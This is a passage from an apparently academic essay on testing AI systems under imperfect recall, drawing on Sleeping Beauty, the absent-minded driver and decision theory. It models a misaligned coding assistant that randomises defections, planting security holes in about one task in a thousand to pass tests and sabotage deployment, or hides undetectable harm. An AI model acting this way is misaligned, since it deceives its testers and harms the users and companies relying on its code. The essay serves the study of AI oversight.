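| 1% | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004 | 0.004% |
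| 0.1% | 37% | 10 | 3.7 | 27% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 1 | 0.9 | 48% |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The naive safety case was based on a fixed defection rate of 1%. At that rate, a clean record makes it almost certain that the assistant is aligned, and the company should expect about 0.004 holes over the whole deployment. If a misaligned assistant instead chooses its rate, the same record leaves a 27% chance that it is misaligned, and the company should expect 2.7 holes, roughly 600 times as many. Assuming a rate of 1%, ten times what a strategic assistant would choose, was incautious because an assistant that defects more often is easier to catch, which makes the tests look more powerful than they are.

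The tests still greatly reduce the number of holes the assistant can expect to plant. If it could tell tests from deployment, it would be certain to pass and would plant 10,000 holes. That is about 2,700 times the average of 3.7 that its best plan gives when it cannot tell them apart.

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of ratio, which compares what a player can earn with and without perfect recall. The driver's ratio is 3, since he would be certain to get home if he could remember passing an exit. The paper shows that when a single player plans optimally, forgetting can cause a loss only through absentmindedness or chance events outside the player's control. The basic model has no chance events, so the assistant's loss comes entirely from absentmindedness.

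Forgetting can also benefit the agent that forgets. In an example from the same paper, Alice has a little money and can try an investment bot, starting with a free trial. A bot that cannot tell whether the trial is over does best to cooperate throughout, so Alice trusts it with her money and both gain. A bot with perfect recall would cooperate during the trial and then take the money. Alice foresees this and declines to use the bot, which leaves both worse off.

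### Why randomising needs absentmindedness

Most decision makers gain nothing by randomising, because some fixed policy always does at least as well as any random one. Piccione and Rubinstein, following Isbell, give a proof of this that also shows how an absentminded agent differs.

An agent that passes through each information set at most once can do at least as well with a fixed policy as with a random one. If its behaviour outside one information set is held fixed, its expected payoff is the average of what each action in that set would lead to, weighted by the probability of choosing that action. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the agent loses nothing by always taking the best action there. Repeating this step for each information set in turn makes the whole policy fixed without lowering the expected payoff. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* extends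 the result to games with several players, where an agent that is not absentminded always has a fixed policy among its best replies to whatever the others do.

The argument fails for the tested AI because a single path passes through the same information set N + 1 times by the end of the first deployment episode. Raising q changes the AI's behaviour at all of those points. The payoff therefore contains higher powers of q, so its graph is a curve instead of a straight line, and its maximum can lie between q = 0 and q = 1.

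Piccione and Rubinstein also prove a converse, that for any absentminded agent there are payoffs under which randomising beats every fixed policy. Some path requires such an agent to take two different actions in the same information set. If the outcome of this path is worth 1 and every other outcome 0, no fixed policy can reach the valuable outcome, but a policy that gives every action some probability sometimes will. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) contains a one-player game of this kind, in which every fixed strategy earns 0. The coding assistant is in the same position. It earns 0 if it always defects, because it fails the tests, and 0 if it always complies, because complying is worth nothing to it. It can earn more than 0 only by passing the tests and then defecting.

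A single coin toss that decides the AI's behaviour in every episode cannot produce that combination, just as it could not for the investing AI. If the toss makes the AI comply throughout with probability p, its expected payoff is p × M × u, which is never more than the better fixed policy earns. For the coding assistant, u = 0, so the expected payoff is zero.

### Where a model without a coin gets its randomness

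Language models usually pick each word by a random draw, so a tested model may have all the randomness it needs. But a developer can also run a model deterministically, so that the same input always produces the same output. Such a model can still achieve nearly everything that randomising would, as long as its tasks vary.

Suppose the coding company has 11,000 different tasks. It draws 1,000 of them at random for testing and keeps the other 10,000 for deployment. A deterministic assistant recognises each task but does not know whether it was drawn for testing. It could plan to plant a hole in each of ten particular tasks and write secure code in the rest. The chance that all ten are deployment tasks is about 39%, and if they are, it plants exactly ten holes. It therefore averages 3.9 holes, slightly more than the 3.7 of the assistant that tosses coins, because a task drawn for testing can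 never come up in deployment.

This is consistent with the proof that randomising helps only under absentmindedness. The company already supplied the randomness by shuffling the tasks. Each task is now its own information set, and the assistant meets it only once, so the assistant is not absentminded and gains nothing by randomising its own choices.

Exact repeats remove this advantage. If the company gives a deterministic assistant the same task a thousand times, it gets the same answer each time and learns no more than from one test. If a tested task comes up again in deployment, the assistant will repeat its answer, so it cannot pass the test and then defect on that task. If the company tested the assistant on every task it would ever meet, the assistant could only fail or comply throughout. An assistant that randomises is harder to control in this way because it can pass a test and then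 defect on the same task in deployment.

Varied tasks also let the AI choose where to defect. Tewolde and colleagues, in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, model an AI that is tested in several scenarios, such as driving in the city, on the motorway and off-road. They observe that the AI may never defect in one scenario because it hopes to defect in another.

For example, suppose that two kinds of task are equally common, that complying is worth 0 in both, and that defecting is worth 10 in one kind and 1 in the other. With three tests, the AI does best to defect in a quarter of all tasks. Spreading its defections evenly over both kinds earns 0.58 per deployment episode, while defecting in half of the valuable tasks and none of the others earns 1.05. Both plans have the same overall rate of defection and the same chance of passing, so a low average rate doesn't show that the rate is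 low in the tasks that matter most.

With many scenarios, the AI must choose many probabilities together, and no efficient method is certain to find the best ones. This difficulty may not protect the tester much. Tewolde and colleagues tried simple methods, which improve a policy in small steps, on problems in which a tester simulates an AI. The largest such problem they tabulated has about four million nodes. An exact solver finished only on the three smallest, which have at most about 13,000 nodes, and the simple methods also found the best plan on those three.

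### Harm that the tester does not see

All of these results assume that the tester notices every defection. Kovařík and colleagues add an undetectable action, *pretend*, to the model. An AI that can pretend never complies, and chooses only between pretending and defecting openly, which is more valuable.

If v is the value of pretending in a deployment episode, the AI's problem is the same as before with v in place of u. It mixes pretending and open defection if v is below 1/(N + 1), and otherwise it always pretends. Suppose the coding assistant can plant a hole so subtle that nobody will find it, worth a hundredth of an open one. Then v = 0.01, and the assistant pretends every time if there are at least 99 tests. With 1,000 tests, it is certain to pass, and over 10,000 tasks it gains as much as it would from 100 open defections. When complying was its only way to pass, it could expect to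 gain the equivalent of 3.7 open defections.

If the harm to the company is proportional to what the assistant gains, a modest blind spot removes most of the benefit of testing. Further tests do not help, because they move the assistant away from open defection but it still does, in every episode, whatever harm it can hide. Kovařík and colleagues warn against concluding from the basic model that a large enough test set can make the harm from a misaligned AI arbitrarily small.

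A tester who misses defections at random is in a much better position. Suppose she notices any given defection with probability 1/10, and the assistant cannot predict which ones she will notice. With u = 0, its best plan is to defect ten times as often, in about 1% of tasks. It again passes with a probability of 37%, and then plants about 100 holes. Roughly the same would happen if she noticed every defection but ran only 100 tests, so she can make up for the ones she misses by running ten times as many tests. This does not work against pretending, because the assistant knows in advance which harms she will miss.

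The opposite error is to mistake an accident for a defection. An aligned assistant that accidentally leaves a hole in 0.1% of its tasks has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without leaving one. A misaligned assistant following its best plan has the same chance. If the tester cannot tell accidents from sabotage, she learns nothing from the result about whether the assistant is aligned. She could forgive a few failures, but a misaligned assistant could then plan around the new rule.

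These problems are more serious for some tasks than for others. Chen and colleagues say that a tester can verify, for example, a proof of a mathematical conjecture. They are more doubtful about tasks that involve long-term planning and execution, and suspect that the most economically valuable tasks may also be the hardest to evaluate and to simulate convincingly.

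## How likely the agent should think it is that it is deployed

Once an episode has begun, an AI has to judge how likely it is that it is deployed. It did not need to do this when it chose its plan. Philosophers call a degree of belief about one's own place in the world a *self-locating credence*. They disagree about how to form one, and the same AI can be fairly sure that it is deployed under one of the two main rules and fairly sure that it is not under the other.

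### Sleeping Beauty

Most of the argument has been about one example, which *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) made famous. Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that makes her forget the first waking. She knows all this, and every waking feels the same. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

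The example descends from one in Piccione and Rubinstein's paper on the absent-minded driver. They gave reasons for two answers, 1/2 and 1/3, and did not choose between them. Elga argues for 1/3. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favor either day, so she should consider Monday and Tuesday equally likely. If instead she learned that it was Monday, she should give heads a credence of 1/2. The researchers wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could wait to toss it until that night, and a fair coin not yet tossed has an even chance of landing heads. Monday with heads is therefore as likely as Monday with tails, which is as likely as Tuesday with tails. The three credences must add up to 1, so each is 1/3.

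David Lewis replied in 2001 that Beauty learns nothing relevant to the coin when she wakes. She always knew that she would wake up, so her credence in heads should stay at 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the tails wakings. If she then learns that it is Monday, she can rule out the Tuesday waking, and her credence in heads rises to 2/3. This is awkward if the coin has not been tossed yet, because she would be 2/3 confident that a fair coin will land heads. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, adds that Beauty would know on Sunday that she would become more confident in heads on Monday. Someone could sell her one bet on each day and be certain to profit overall.

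Many later defenders of 1/2 avoid this by keeping the credence at 1/2 even after she learns the day, a view known as *double halving*. Bostrom's *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (2006) presented an early version as a hybrid of the two standard views. Decision theorists also use this version of halving for forgetful agents, and "halving" below refers to it.

### Two general rules

*Thirding* gives each possible episode a credence equal to the probability that it occurs divided by the expected number of episodes. Each of Beauty's three possible wakings occurs with probability 1/2, and she expects 1.5 wakings, so each gets a credence of 1/3.

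Under *halving*, each course of events in which the agent acts at least once keeps its initial probability, rescaled if the agent can rule out some other course. The agent then splits that probability evenly among the episodes in the course. Heads therefore keeps its probability of 1/2, and the two tails wakings get 1/4 each.

Piccione and Rubinstein call thirding *consistency* and halving *Z-consistency*. As Chen and colleagues note, other authors call thirding the *self-indication assumption* and halving the *self-sampling assumption*, though the second name also covers some other rules. Tewolde and colleagues show that the two rules can differ only if the agent is absentminded, meaning that some course of events contains more than one episode that looks like the present one. Otherwise, halving has no probability to split between episodes, and thirding counts no course more than once.

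### Arguments for and against each rule

A quick argument for thirding is that if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of all wakings would follow heads. Frank Arntzenius replies that this shows which odds Beauty should accept, not what she should believe. If you have to bet on a fair coin, and the bet counts twice if it lands tails, you should bet as though heads had a probability of 1/3, although you know that it is 1/2. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a halver may accept a bet at each waking that loses money on average, but for the same reason, this does not refute halving.

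Elga's two-step argument does not rely on betting, but it conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which many people find attractive. On Sunday, a thirder is certain that her credence in heads will be 1/3 on Monday, when she will have received no surprising news and will not yet have taken the drug. The principle would require her to adopt that credence now, but 1/3 is plainly wrong for a fair coin on Sunday. Elga rejects the principle because Beauty's position in time has no bearing on the coin on Sunday but does when she wakes, since the coin must have landed tails if it is Tuesday. Conitzer doubts that thirders really violate the principle, because the objection is based on Monday alone and Beauty cannot tell Monday from Tuesday.

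Conitzer's own example uses the Reflection Principle against halving. Researchers toss two fair coins and wake Beauty on both days, again erasing her memory in between. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, but she cannot tell which one she is seeing. If she sees heads, that gives her no evidence about whether the two coins match, so her credence that they match should be 1/2. A halver rules out the course in which both coins landed tails and considers the other three equally likely. The coins match in only one of these, so her credence is 1/3, as it would be if she saw tails. On Sunday, then, a halver knows that her credence will drop to 1/3 whatever she sees, and will return to 1/2 as soon as someone tells her the day. Thirding gives 1/2 throughout. A halver can get the right answer by treating the present waking as a random draw from all the wakings in its course,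 but Conitzer notes that two people with the same information can then disagree.

*Too clever by halving* (Button, Rothschild and Spectre, 2024) gives two arguments meant to work against every kind of halver. In the first, a second coin decides whether Beauty's single waking after heads falls on Monday or Tuesday. A halver should think this irrelevant and still answer 1/2. But if Beauty learns that it is Monday, she can rule out one of the two heads cases, which lowers her credence in heads to 1/3. Learning that it is Tuesday has the same effect. Since it must be one of those days, she should give heads 1/3 without being told which.

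Their second argument uses 40,000 numbered coins. Beauty is awake on both days, and a screen shows her the numbers of some of the coins that landed heads. Each of these coins appears on only one of the two days, chosen by a second toss, and coins that landed tails never appear. On either day the screen shows about 10,000 numbers and leaves out about 30,000, of which about a third belong to coins that landed heads. If someone picked a coin at random beforehand and its number is missing, Beauty should be about 1/3 confident that it landed heads. Button and colleagues argue that she learns exactly the same thing from a missing number as she does from waking up in the version with the second coin. This argument also relies on frequencies, but Arntzenius's reply does not apply, because Beauty considers many coins at one moment instead of one bet many times over.

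A halver can insist that the other coins affect the probability. But with only two coins, a common version of halving gives 1/3 if the other coin's number is on the screen and 3/7 if it is not, even though the coins are independent.

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, agrees that Beauty's evidence supports a credence of 1/3 in heads but still recommends 1/2. He argues that, from Sunday's point of view, a forgetful person can expect the most accurate beliefs from a way of updating that leaves heads at 1/2. This defends halving only as a way of coping with memory loss. Thirding now has the stronger case as an account of what the evidence supports.

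### From wakings to tests

With one test, one deployment episode and q = 1/2, a tested AI is in Beauty's position, except that its own choice in the test replaces the coin. The run has one episode if the AI defects in the test and two if it complies. Under thirding, the three possible episodes are equally likely, so the AI's credence in deployment is 1/3. Under halving, the run that ends in the test has probability 1/2 and each episode of the longer run has probability 1/4, so the AI's credence in deployment is 1/4.

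Elga's second step is especially natural here, because the AI makes its choice after the test has begun. Under Lewis's version, an AI that learned it was in the test would have to be 2/3 confident that it was about to defect, even though it would decide by tossing a fair coin.

The same reasoning works for any number of episodes. The AI is certain to reach the first test, reaches the second with probability q, the third with probability q², and so on. It reaches each of the M deployment episodes with probability q^N. By thirding, its credence that it is deployed is therefore

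M × q^N / (1 + q + q² + … + q^(N−1) + M × q^N).

By halving, the AI gives the runs in which it passes their original probability, q^N. Of the N + M episodes in such a run, M are deployment episodes, so its credence is

q^N × M/(N + M).

The coding assistant in the earlier example faces 1,000 tests and 10,000 real tasks, and plants a security hole in one task in 1,001. It has a 37% chance of passing. Since the company stops testing at the first hole, the average run has about 633 tests and, counting failed runs as having none, about 3,681 deployment episodes. By thirding, the assistant's credence that it is deployed is 3,681/(3,681 + 633), or about 85%. By halving, it is 0.368 × 10/11, or about 33%.

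Under both rules, if the assistant passes in this run, 10 of every 11 episodes are real. The rules differ on how likely such a run is. Halving leaves the probability at 37%. Thirding raises it to 94%, because a passing run contains 11,000 episodes in which the assistant might find itself, and a failing run contains at most 1,000.

This also makes thirding more sensitive to the details of the procedure. Chen and colleagues have the tester run all N tests even if the AI defects in an early one. Failing runs then last longer, which lowers the credence in deployment from 85% to 79% under thirding. The credence stays at 33% under halving, which gives a failing run the same weight however long it is.

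### An agent that expects to defect

Beauty cannot influence her coin, but the assistant's credence that it is deployed depends on its own policy. The next table shows the effect of varying how often the assistant defects, with 1,000 tests and 10,000 tasks as before.

| Chance of defecting in each episode | Credence in deployment by thirding | Credence in deployment by halving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 91% |
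| 0.01% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 85% | 33% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.004% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

An assistant that expects to defect often should expect to be in an early test, because it will rarely reach a later one. If it defects 1% of the time, then under thirding it should be 90% confident that this is one of the first 230 tests. If it always defects, it can be certain that this is the first test.

The assistant therefore cannot settle the probability that it is deployed before deciding how often to defect. The driver without a coin had the same problem. If the assistant always complied, it would be 91% confident of being deployed, and might conclude that it could safely defect. But if it reasoned like that in every episode, it would never get past the first test.

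### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Both rules treat all the episodes within one run as equally likely, whatever weight they give to passing. This assumption is why a simulation can deter an agent, and Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* defends it with a story. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never lies. The Force writes that it has built a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, and that the duplicate is having exactly the same experiences, including reading this message. If the duplicate does not surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture him.

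Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and so should surrender. He can't use his memories of growing up as Dr. Evil to tell which he is, because the duplicate has the same memories. Similarly, an AI that remembers no earlier test should not infer that this is the first one.

The threat works on Dr. Evil because he cares what happens to him, whether he is the original or the duplicate. A test can influence even an AI that doesn't care about itself, because an AI that fails loses the chance to act in deployment.

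Elga calls the principle behind the story Indifference. It requires equal credence in two predicaments only when they belong to the same possible world and are indistinguishable to whoever is in them. It does not require people to take seriously every fantasy in which things would seem just as they do now, because most of those belong to other possible worlds. For the same reason, it cannot settle the choice between thirding and halving, which differ in the weights they give to different courses of events.

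In Elga's argument for Indifference, researchers duplicate a man called Al overnight. They also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads and does not affect the duplication. When Al wakes, his credence in heads should be 10%, and it should stay at 10% if he learns that he is the original. The controversial premise is that it should also be 10% if he learns only that either the coin landed heads and he is the original, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

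If all three claims are true, "tails and original" and "tails and duplicate" must each be nine times as likely as "heads and original". Tails has a total credence of 90%, so each tails case gets 45%. "Heads and original" then gets 5%, and "heads and duplicate" gets the remaining 5%, so Al is equally likely to be either man.

To support the controversial premise, Elga imagines that the coin determines who wakes up. If it lands heads, the original wakes and the duplicate stays in a coma, and if it lands tails, the reverse happens. Someone would wake in this state either way, so Al seems to learn nothing about the coin from waking.

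Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, thinks this step is mistaken. On waking, Al learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is the original, so he becomes as uncertain about the coin as he is about his identity. Weatherson compares him to a woman who knows that a man rolled a die to choose which horse to back. If she hears that he has won, she can no longer be sure that each number had one chance in six, because the number rolled must match the winning horse and she knows nothing about horses.

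The premise does seem to assume what it is meant to prove. Suppose Al's credence that he is the original would be w if both men were certain to wake. In the coma case, his credence in heads should then be 0.1w/(0.1w + 0.9(1 − w)), which equals 10% only if w is 1/2.

Weatherson objects more broadly that Indifference turns ignorance into a precise number. A roulette player has good reason to give every slot the same probability, but Al simply does not know who he is. He could treat the two possibilities alike by giving each a range of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.8. Weatherson also shows that the principle has trouble with infinitely many duplicates, since each would get a credence of zero and the zeros would not add up to one.

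The problem with infinity does not arise if the tester runs a finite number of episodes. The complaint about ignorance is stronger, although a tested AI has more information than Al does, because it knows how many episodes of each kind there can be and how often a system with its policy would reach them. Halvers will answer that these frequencies do not settle what the AI should believe.

On another view, a person's evidence depends on their actual surroundings, so the real Dr. Evil might have evidence that he is on the moon. Such evidence would not help a deployed AI that could not distinguish it from what it sees in a test.

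Elga is uneasy about his own conclusion because it seems odd that the fate of the Earth should depend on who can build more brains in vats. Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by building hundreds that shared his experiences and would suffer if they surrendered. The Force could respond with thousands that would suffer if they did not surrender, and Dr. Evil could answer with millions of his own.

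### Confident of deployment but still complying

The numbers similarly affect a tested AI's credence, but not its best plan. Under thirding, the coding assistant is 85% confident that it is already deployed. If it is, planting a security hole is worth 1 to it and writing secure code is worth 0. Yet its best plan, judged before the first test, is to write secure code in 99.9% of its tasks.

Halving makes this less striking, but a one-in-three chance that the assistant can safely plant a hole still seems to justify doing so more than once in a thousand tasks. The mismatch is clearer when the length of the deployment changes. The best plan is the same whether there is one real task or a million, but thirding would give the assistant a credence in deployment of about 0.06% in the first case and 99.8% in the second.

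## Whether the agent keeps to its plan when it acts

Under thirding, the coding assistant should be 85% confident during any given task that it is already deployed. It gains by planting a security hole in deployment, yet its best plan is to do so in only one task in 1,001. These figures are consistent because the assistant must also consider how much it would lose if the task were a test.

### What a failed test would cost

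Planting a hole now is worth 1 to the assistant if it is deployed, but forfeits the whole deployment if it is in a test. An assistant that complies in its last test can expect to plant about ten holes afterwards. One that complies in its first test can expect to plant only 3.7, because it may still fail one of the other 999. The average loss over all the tests it might be in is about 5.8 holes.

The expected gain from planting a hole is therefore about 0.85 × 1, and the expected loss is about 0.15 × 5.8. Without rounding, both come to 0.853, so the assistant has no reason to plant holes more or less often than it planned.

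With a million real tasks, the assistant's credence would be 99.8%, but it would lose about 582 holes on average if it failed a test, so the expected gain and loss would still be equal.

The same holds for any number of tests. Suppose the AI complies with probability q in every other episode. It reaches each of the M deployment episodes with probability q^N, and defecting there gains it 1 − u. It reaches test number i with probability q^(i−1), and if it complies there, it passes the remaining tests with probability q^(N−i). The product is q^(N−1) for every test, so a late test, which the AI is less likely to reach, puts as much at stake overall as an early one. Adding up the episodes, the gain from defecting and the loss from it are in the proportion

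M × q^N × (1 − u) to N × M × q^(N−1) × [1 − q(1 − u)].

These are equal when q = N/((N + 1)(1 − u)), which is the formula for the best plan when that plan is to randomise. The number of deployment episodes cancels from both sides.

### Two ways to judge a choice

This calculation varies what the AI does now and holds fixed what it does in every other episode. An agent that reasons this way follows *causal decision theory* (CDT), which means it judges an act by its effects. Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver, who controls only his present choice, is an example.

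Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent judges an act by what it should expect given that it chooses that act. An AI that knows it reasons identically in identical episodes should expect to make the same choice in all of them. Deciding to defect now is evidence that it also defected in any earlier test. It therefore compares whole policies, as it would when planning, even though it is already in an episode.

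An agent can combine either theory with either credence rule, and two of the four combinations are compatible with the best plan. Piccione and Rubinstein proved this for CDT with thirding, showing that an agent that expects to follow a best plan everywhere else cannot gain by departing from it in its current decision. Chen and colleagues credit Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer with the proof that EDT with halving is also compatible.

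The second proof is short in the basic testing model. The first test takes place under every policy, so an AI that finds itself in an episode cannot rule out any course of events. Under halving, each course keeps the probability it had at the start. The EDT agent then calculates the same expected payoff for each policy as it would have when planning, so it chooses the same policy.

The other two combinations miscount repeated episodes. An agent that uses thirding gives more credence to a run with many episodes, and an agent that uses EDT expects its choice to apply in every episode of the run. An agent that uses both therefore counts the repetition twice. An agent that uses CDT with halving does not count it at all, because it considers one choice at a time and gives a long run no extra weight.

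The formulas show the same thing. Thirding divides by the expected number of episodes. A CDT agent treats that number as fixed, because the number depends on behaviour elsewhere, so dividing by it cannot change which act is best. For an EDT agent, the number varies with the policy it is considering, so dividing by it changes the ranking.

In *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) works this out for the driver, whose best plan is to continue with probability 2/3. If the driver uses EDT and thirding, at the exit he prefers to continue with probability 0.53. If he uses EDT and halving, his payoffs at the exit are exactly those he calculated in the bar. Schwarz concludes that the paradox depends on thirding.

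Oddly, however, a halver who tosses a coin that tells him to continue two times out of three must think that, if this is the first exit, the coin has only an even chance of telling him to continue. If he instead multiplies his credence that he is at each exit by the coin's ordinary odds, he will not arrive at his original plan.

None of this matters for an agent that is not absentminded, because the two credence rules then agree, and Tewolde and colleagues show that the two decision theories also agree.

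### One test, four combinations

The differences are clearest with one test and an AI that is indifferent between complying in deployment and not being deployed (u = 0). Its expected payoff at the planning stage is M × q(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1/2 however long the deployment is.

If there are ten deployment episodes and the AI complies half the time, its credence under thirding that it is deployed is 5/6. A CDT agent that defects gains 1 if it is deployed. If it is in the test, it loses the five defections it could expect in deployment. The expected gain and loss are both 5/6, so it has no reason to change its plan.

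An EDT agent with thirding is more optimistic. A run in which it passes contains eleven episodes, and a run in which it fails contains one, so it is 11/12 confident that this is a run in which it passes. That makes the risk of failing look small, and it prefers a policy that defects more often. With M deployment episodes, its preferred policy maximises q(1 − q)/(1 + Mq), and the solution is

q = (√(1 + M) − 1)/M.

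A CDT agent with halving errs in the opposite direction. At q = 1/2, its credence in deployment is only 5/11. It expects defecting to gain 0.45 and lose 2.7, so it prefers to comply. The expected gain and loss are equal only when it complies 77% of the time elsewhere. For any M, its stable value of q is 1 minus the stable value for EDT with thirding.

Lipman's rule, under which a new policy governs the present episode and all later ones, gives a fifth answer. If an AI that uses thirding has been complying with probability c, it prefers the new policy q = 1/2 − c(M + 1)/4. It would keep its existing policy only if c = 2/(M + 5).

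| Way of reasoning | Deployment episodes | Probability of complying, and so of passing | Defection rate once deployed | Defections in deployment on average, counting failures as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan, CDT with thirding, EDT with halving | 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| EDT with thirding | 1 | 0.41 | 59% | 0.24 |
| CDT with halving | 1 | 0.59 | 41% | 0.24 |
| New policy for this episode and later ones | 1 | 0.33 | 67% | 0.22 |
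| Best plan, CDT with thirding, EDT with halving | 10 | 0.50 | 50% | 2.50 |
| EDT with thirding | 10 | 0.23 | 77% | 1.78 |
| CDT with halving | 10 | 0.77 | 23% | 1.78 |
| New policy for this episode and later ones | 10 | 0.13 | 87% | 1.16 |

Only the best plan is unaffected by the length of the deployment. An EDT agent with thirding defects more often as the deployment gets longer, because it becomes more confident that it has already passed the test. With 10,000 deployment episodes, it would comply only 1% of the time, so it would almost always fail its single test.

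An agent that defects more often than it planned is more dangerous if the tester deploys it. But the tester is less likely to deploy it, and in this table the lower chance of deployment always outweighs the added danger. When u = 0, the AI's payoff is the number of times it defects in deployment. The best plan maximises that number, so any departure from the plan lowers the average harm, whether the agent defects more or less often than planned.

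The coding assistant shows the same pattern on a larger scale. With 1,000 tests and 10,000 real tasks, an assistant that used EDT with thirding would plant a hole in about 0.32% of its tasks, instead of the best plan's 0.1%. Its chance of passing would fall from 37% to 4%. It would plant about 32 holes if deployed, but because it would rarely pass, it would average only 1.3, compared with 3.7 under the best plan. With CDT and halving, it would plant a hole in about 0.027% of its tasks, pass 76% of the time, and average 2.1 holes.

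### When the AI is not indifferent to complying

The result that mistakes protect the tester depends on u being 0, because for other values of u the AI isn't trying to maximise the number of defections. Whatever the value of u, the average number of defections is highest when q = N/(N + 1), which is 1/2 with one test. An AI plans to comply less often than this if it dislikes complying, and more often if it gets something out of it.

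The next table gives the average number of defections in deployment for one test and ten deployment episodes, again counting failures as 0.

| Way of reasoning | u = −1 | u = 0 | u = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 1.88 | 2.50 | 0 |
| EDT with thirding | 1.24 | 1.78 | 2.30 |
| CDT with halving | 2.46 | 1.78 | 0 |
| New policy for this episode and later ones | 0.62 | 1.16 | 1.96 |

With u = −1, the best plan is to comply a quarter of the time, but a CDT agent with halving complies 43% of the time. This is worse for the agent, which more often has to do work it dislikes. It is also worse for the tester, because the agent passes more often and still defects in most of its real tasks.

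With u = 0.5, the best plan is to comply every time, which does the tester no harm. An EDT agent with thirding complies only 36% of the time, which is much worse for the tester. The agent is too confident that it has already passed, so it gives up a deployment in which it could have collected half the value of defecting in every episode.

In this last case, if always complying is stable for a CDT agent with thirding, it is also stable for one with halving. An AI that always complies produces only one course of events, and the two credence rules agree when there is only one.

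### Stable policies that are worse than the plan

A policy is stable if an agent that expects to follow it has no reason to change. Every best plan is stable under CDT with thirding, but it does not follow that every stable policy is a good plan.

With two or more tests, always defecting is also stable. If a CDT agent expects all its other copies to defect, it can be certain that it is in the first test. Complying would take it to a second test, which it would fail. It gets nothing either way, so it has no reason to change. Always defecting is not stable with a single test, because complying would lead straight to a deployment in which its copies defect for the full payoff.

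An AI with u = 0.1 that faces nine tests can therefore settle on either complying in every episode or defecting in every episode. Complying is its best plan, but if it expects its copies to defect, it may as well defect too. Chen and colleagues note that if only one policy is stable under CDT with thirding, that policy must be the best plan. This condition fails when there are two or more tests, and they assume that the agent follows its best plan.

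Always defecting is fragile, because the AI gains by complying if there is any chance that the other copies comply, so long as that chance is below the rate in the best plan. But the gain can be so small that almost any other consideration would outweigh it. With nine tests, u = 0.1 and 10,000 deployment episodes, an AI that expects its copies to comply one time in ten gains about 0.0007 by complying, on a scale where one defection in deployment is worth 1.

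Lambert, Marple and Shoham extend this kind of stability to games with several players in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (2018). They define four versions and prove that every finite game has at least one stable outcome of each kind. They call the strictest version *perfect*. In game theory, a perfect policy is usually one that would still be reasonable if players occasionally made mistakes, and always defecting would not be reasonable in that case.

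Other bad policies are harder to correct. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2015) describes an experiment in which researchers wake Beauty three times and erase her memory each time. At each waking she presses Left or Right. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice and $100 if three times.

If Beauty expects to press Left at the other two wakings, pressing Right now raises her payment from $200 to $300. If she expects to press Right at the other two, pressing Right now raises it from $0 to $100. A CDT agent who assumes that her other two choices match each other will therefore press Right every time and get $100, although she would have got $200 by always pressing Left.

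A coin would help her only if she expected to use it. Her best random policy is to press Right with probability 0.15, which is stable and earns about $221 on average. But always pressing Right is still stable, and in this case she strictly prefers Right, so a small doubt about her other choices would not change what she does.

An EDT agent avoids this trap because it expects its other choices to match its present one. In the basic testing model, EDT with halving always avoids it, because all the episodes are in one information set and the agent compares complete policies. But the agent can fall into the trap if it can tell different kinds of episode apart. Suppose an AI has to pass one test marked red and one marked blue, and does not treat its choice in one colour as evidence about its choice in the other. If it expects to defect in blue episodes, it gains nothing by complying in red ones,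 and vice versa, so always defecting is stable under EDT with halving too.

Tewolde and colleagues, crediting Oesterheld and Conitzer, state that in general every best plan is stable under EDT with halving, and every policy stable under EDT with halving is also stable under CDT with thirding. Neither statement is true in reverse. In their example, the best plan earns 5/4, another policy stable under EDT with halving earns 1, and a policy stable only under CDT with thirding earns 0.

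Stable policies that involve randomising are also open to doubt. At the best plan, a CDT agent is indifferent between all values of q. Schwarz asks how the driver could be certain that he would choose exactly 2/3 at the other exit, when he would be equally indifferent there. Schwarz's later post *Absentmindedness and persistent instability* describes a reading of the driver's case that remains unstable even if he may randomise. *Lost memories and useless coins* argues that all four combinations lead to different solutions of the driver's problem, and draws lessons from this for how to formulate CDT. The agreement between CDT with thirding and the best plan therefore covers only which policy an agent could keep, not how it would arrive at that policy.

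### Bets that punish the wrong combination

Philosophers reached the same pairing by analyzing bets. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that a person would accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, uses Dutch books to argue that CDT should be paired with thirding and EDT with halving.

The first set of bets comes from Christopher Hitchcock and makes a halver who follows CDT lose money. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that pays her $15 if the coin lands tails and costs her $15 if it lands heads. At every waking he offers her another, which pays $10 on heads and costs $10 on tails. He adds a cent or two to each bet to make it attractive. Beauty gives heads a credence of 1/2 throughout, so she accepts them all and ends up about $5 worse off however the coin lands. On heads she loses $15 and wins $10, and on tails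 she wins $15 and loses $10 twice.

A halver who follows EDT would refuse the waking bet. She knows that if she accepts it now, she will accept it at every waking, so she stands to win $10 on heads but lose $20 on tails.

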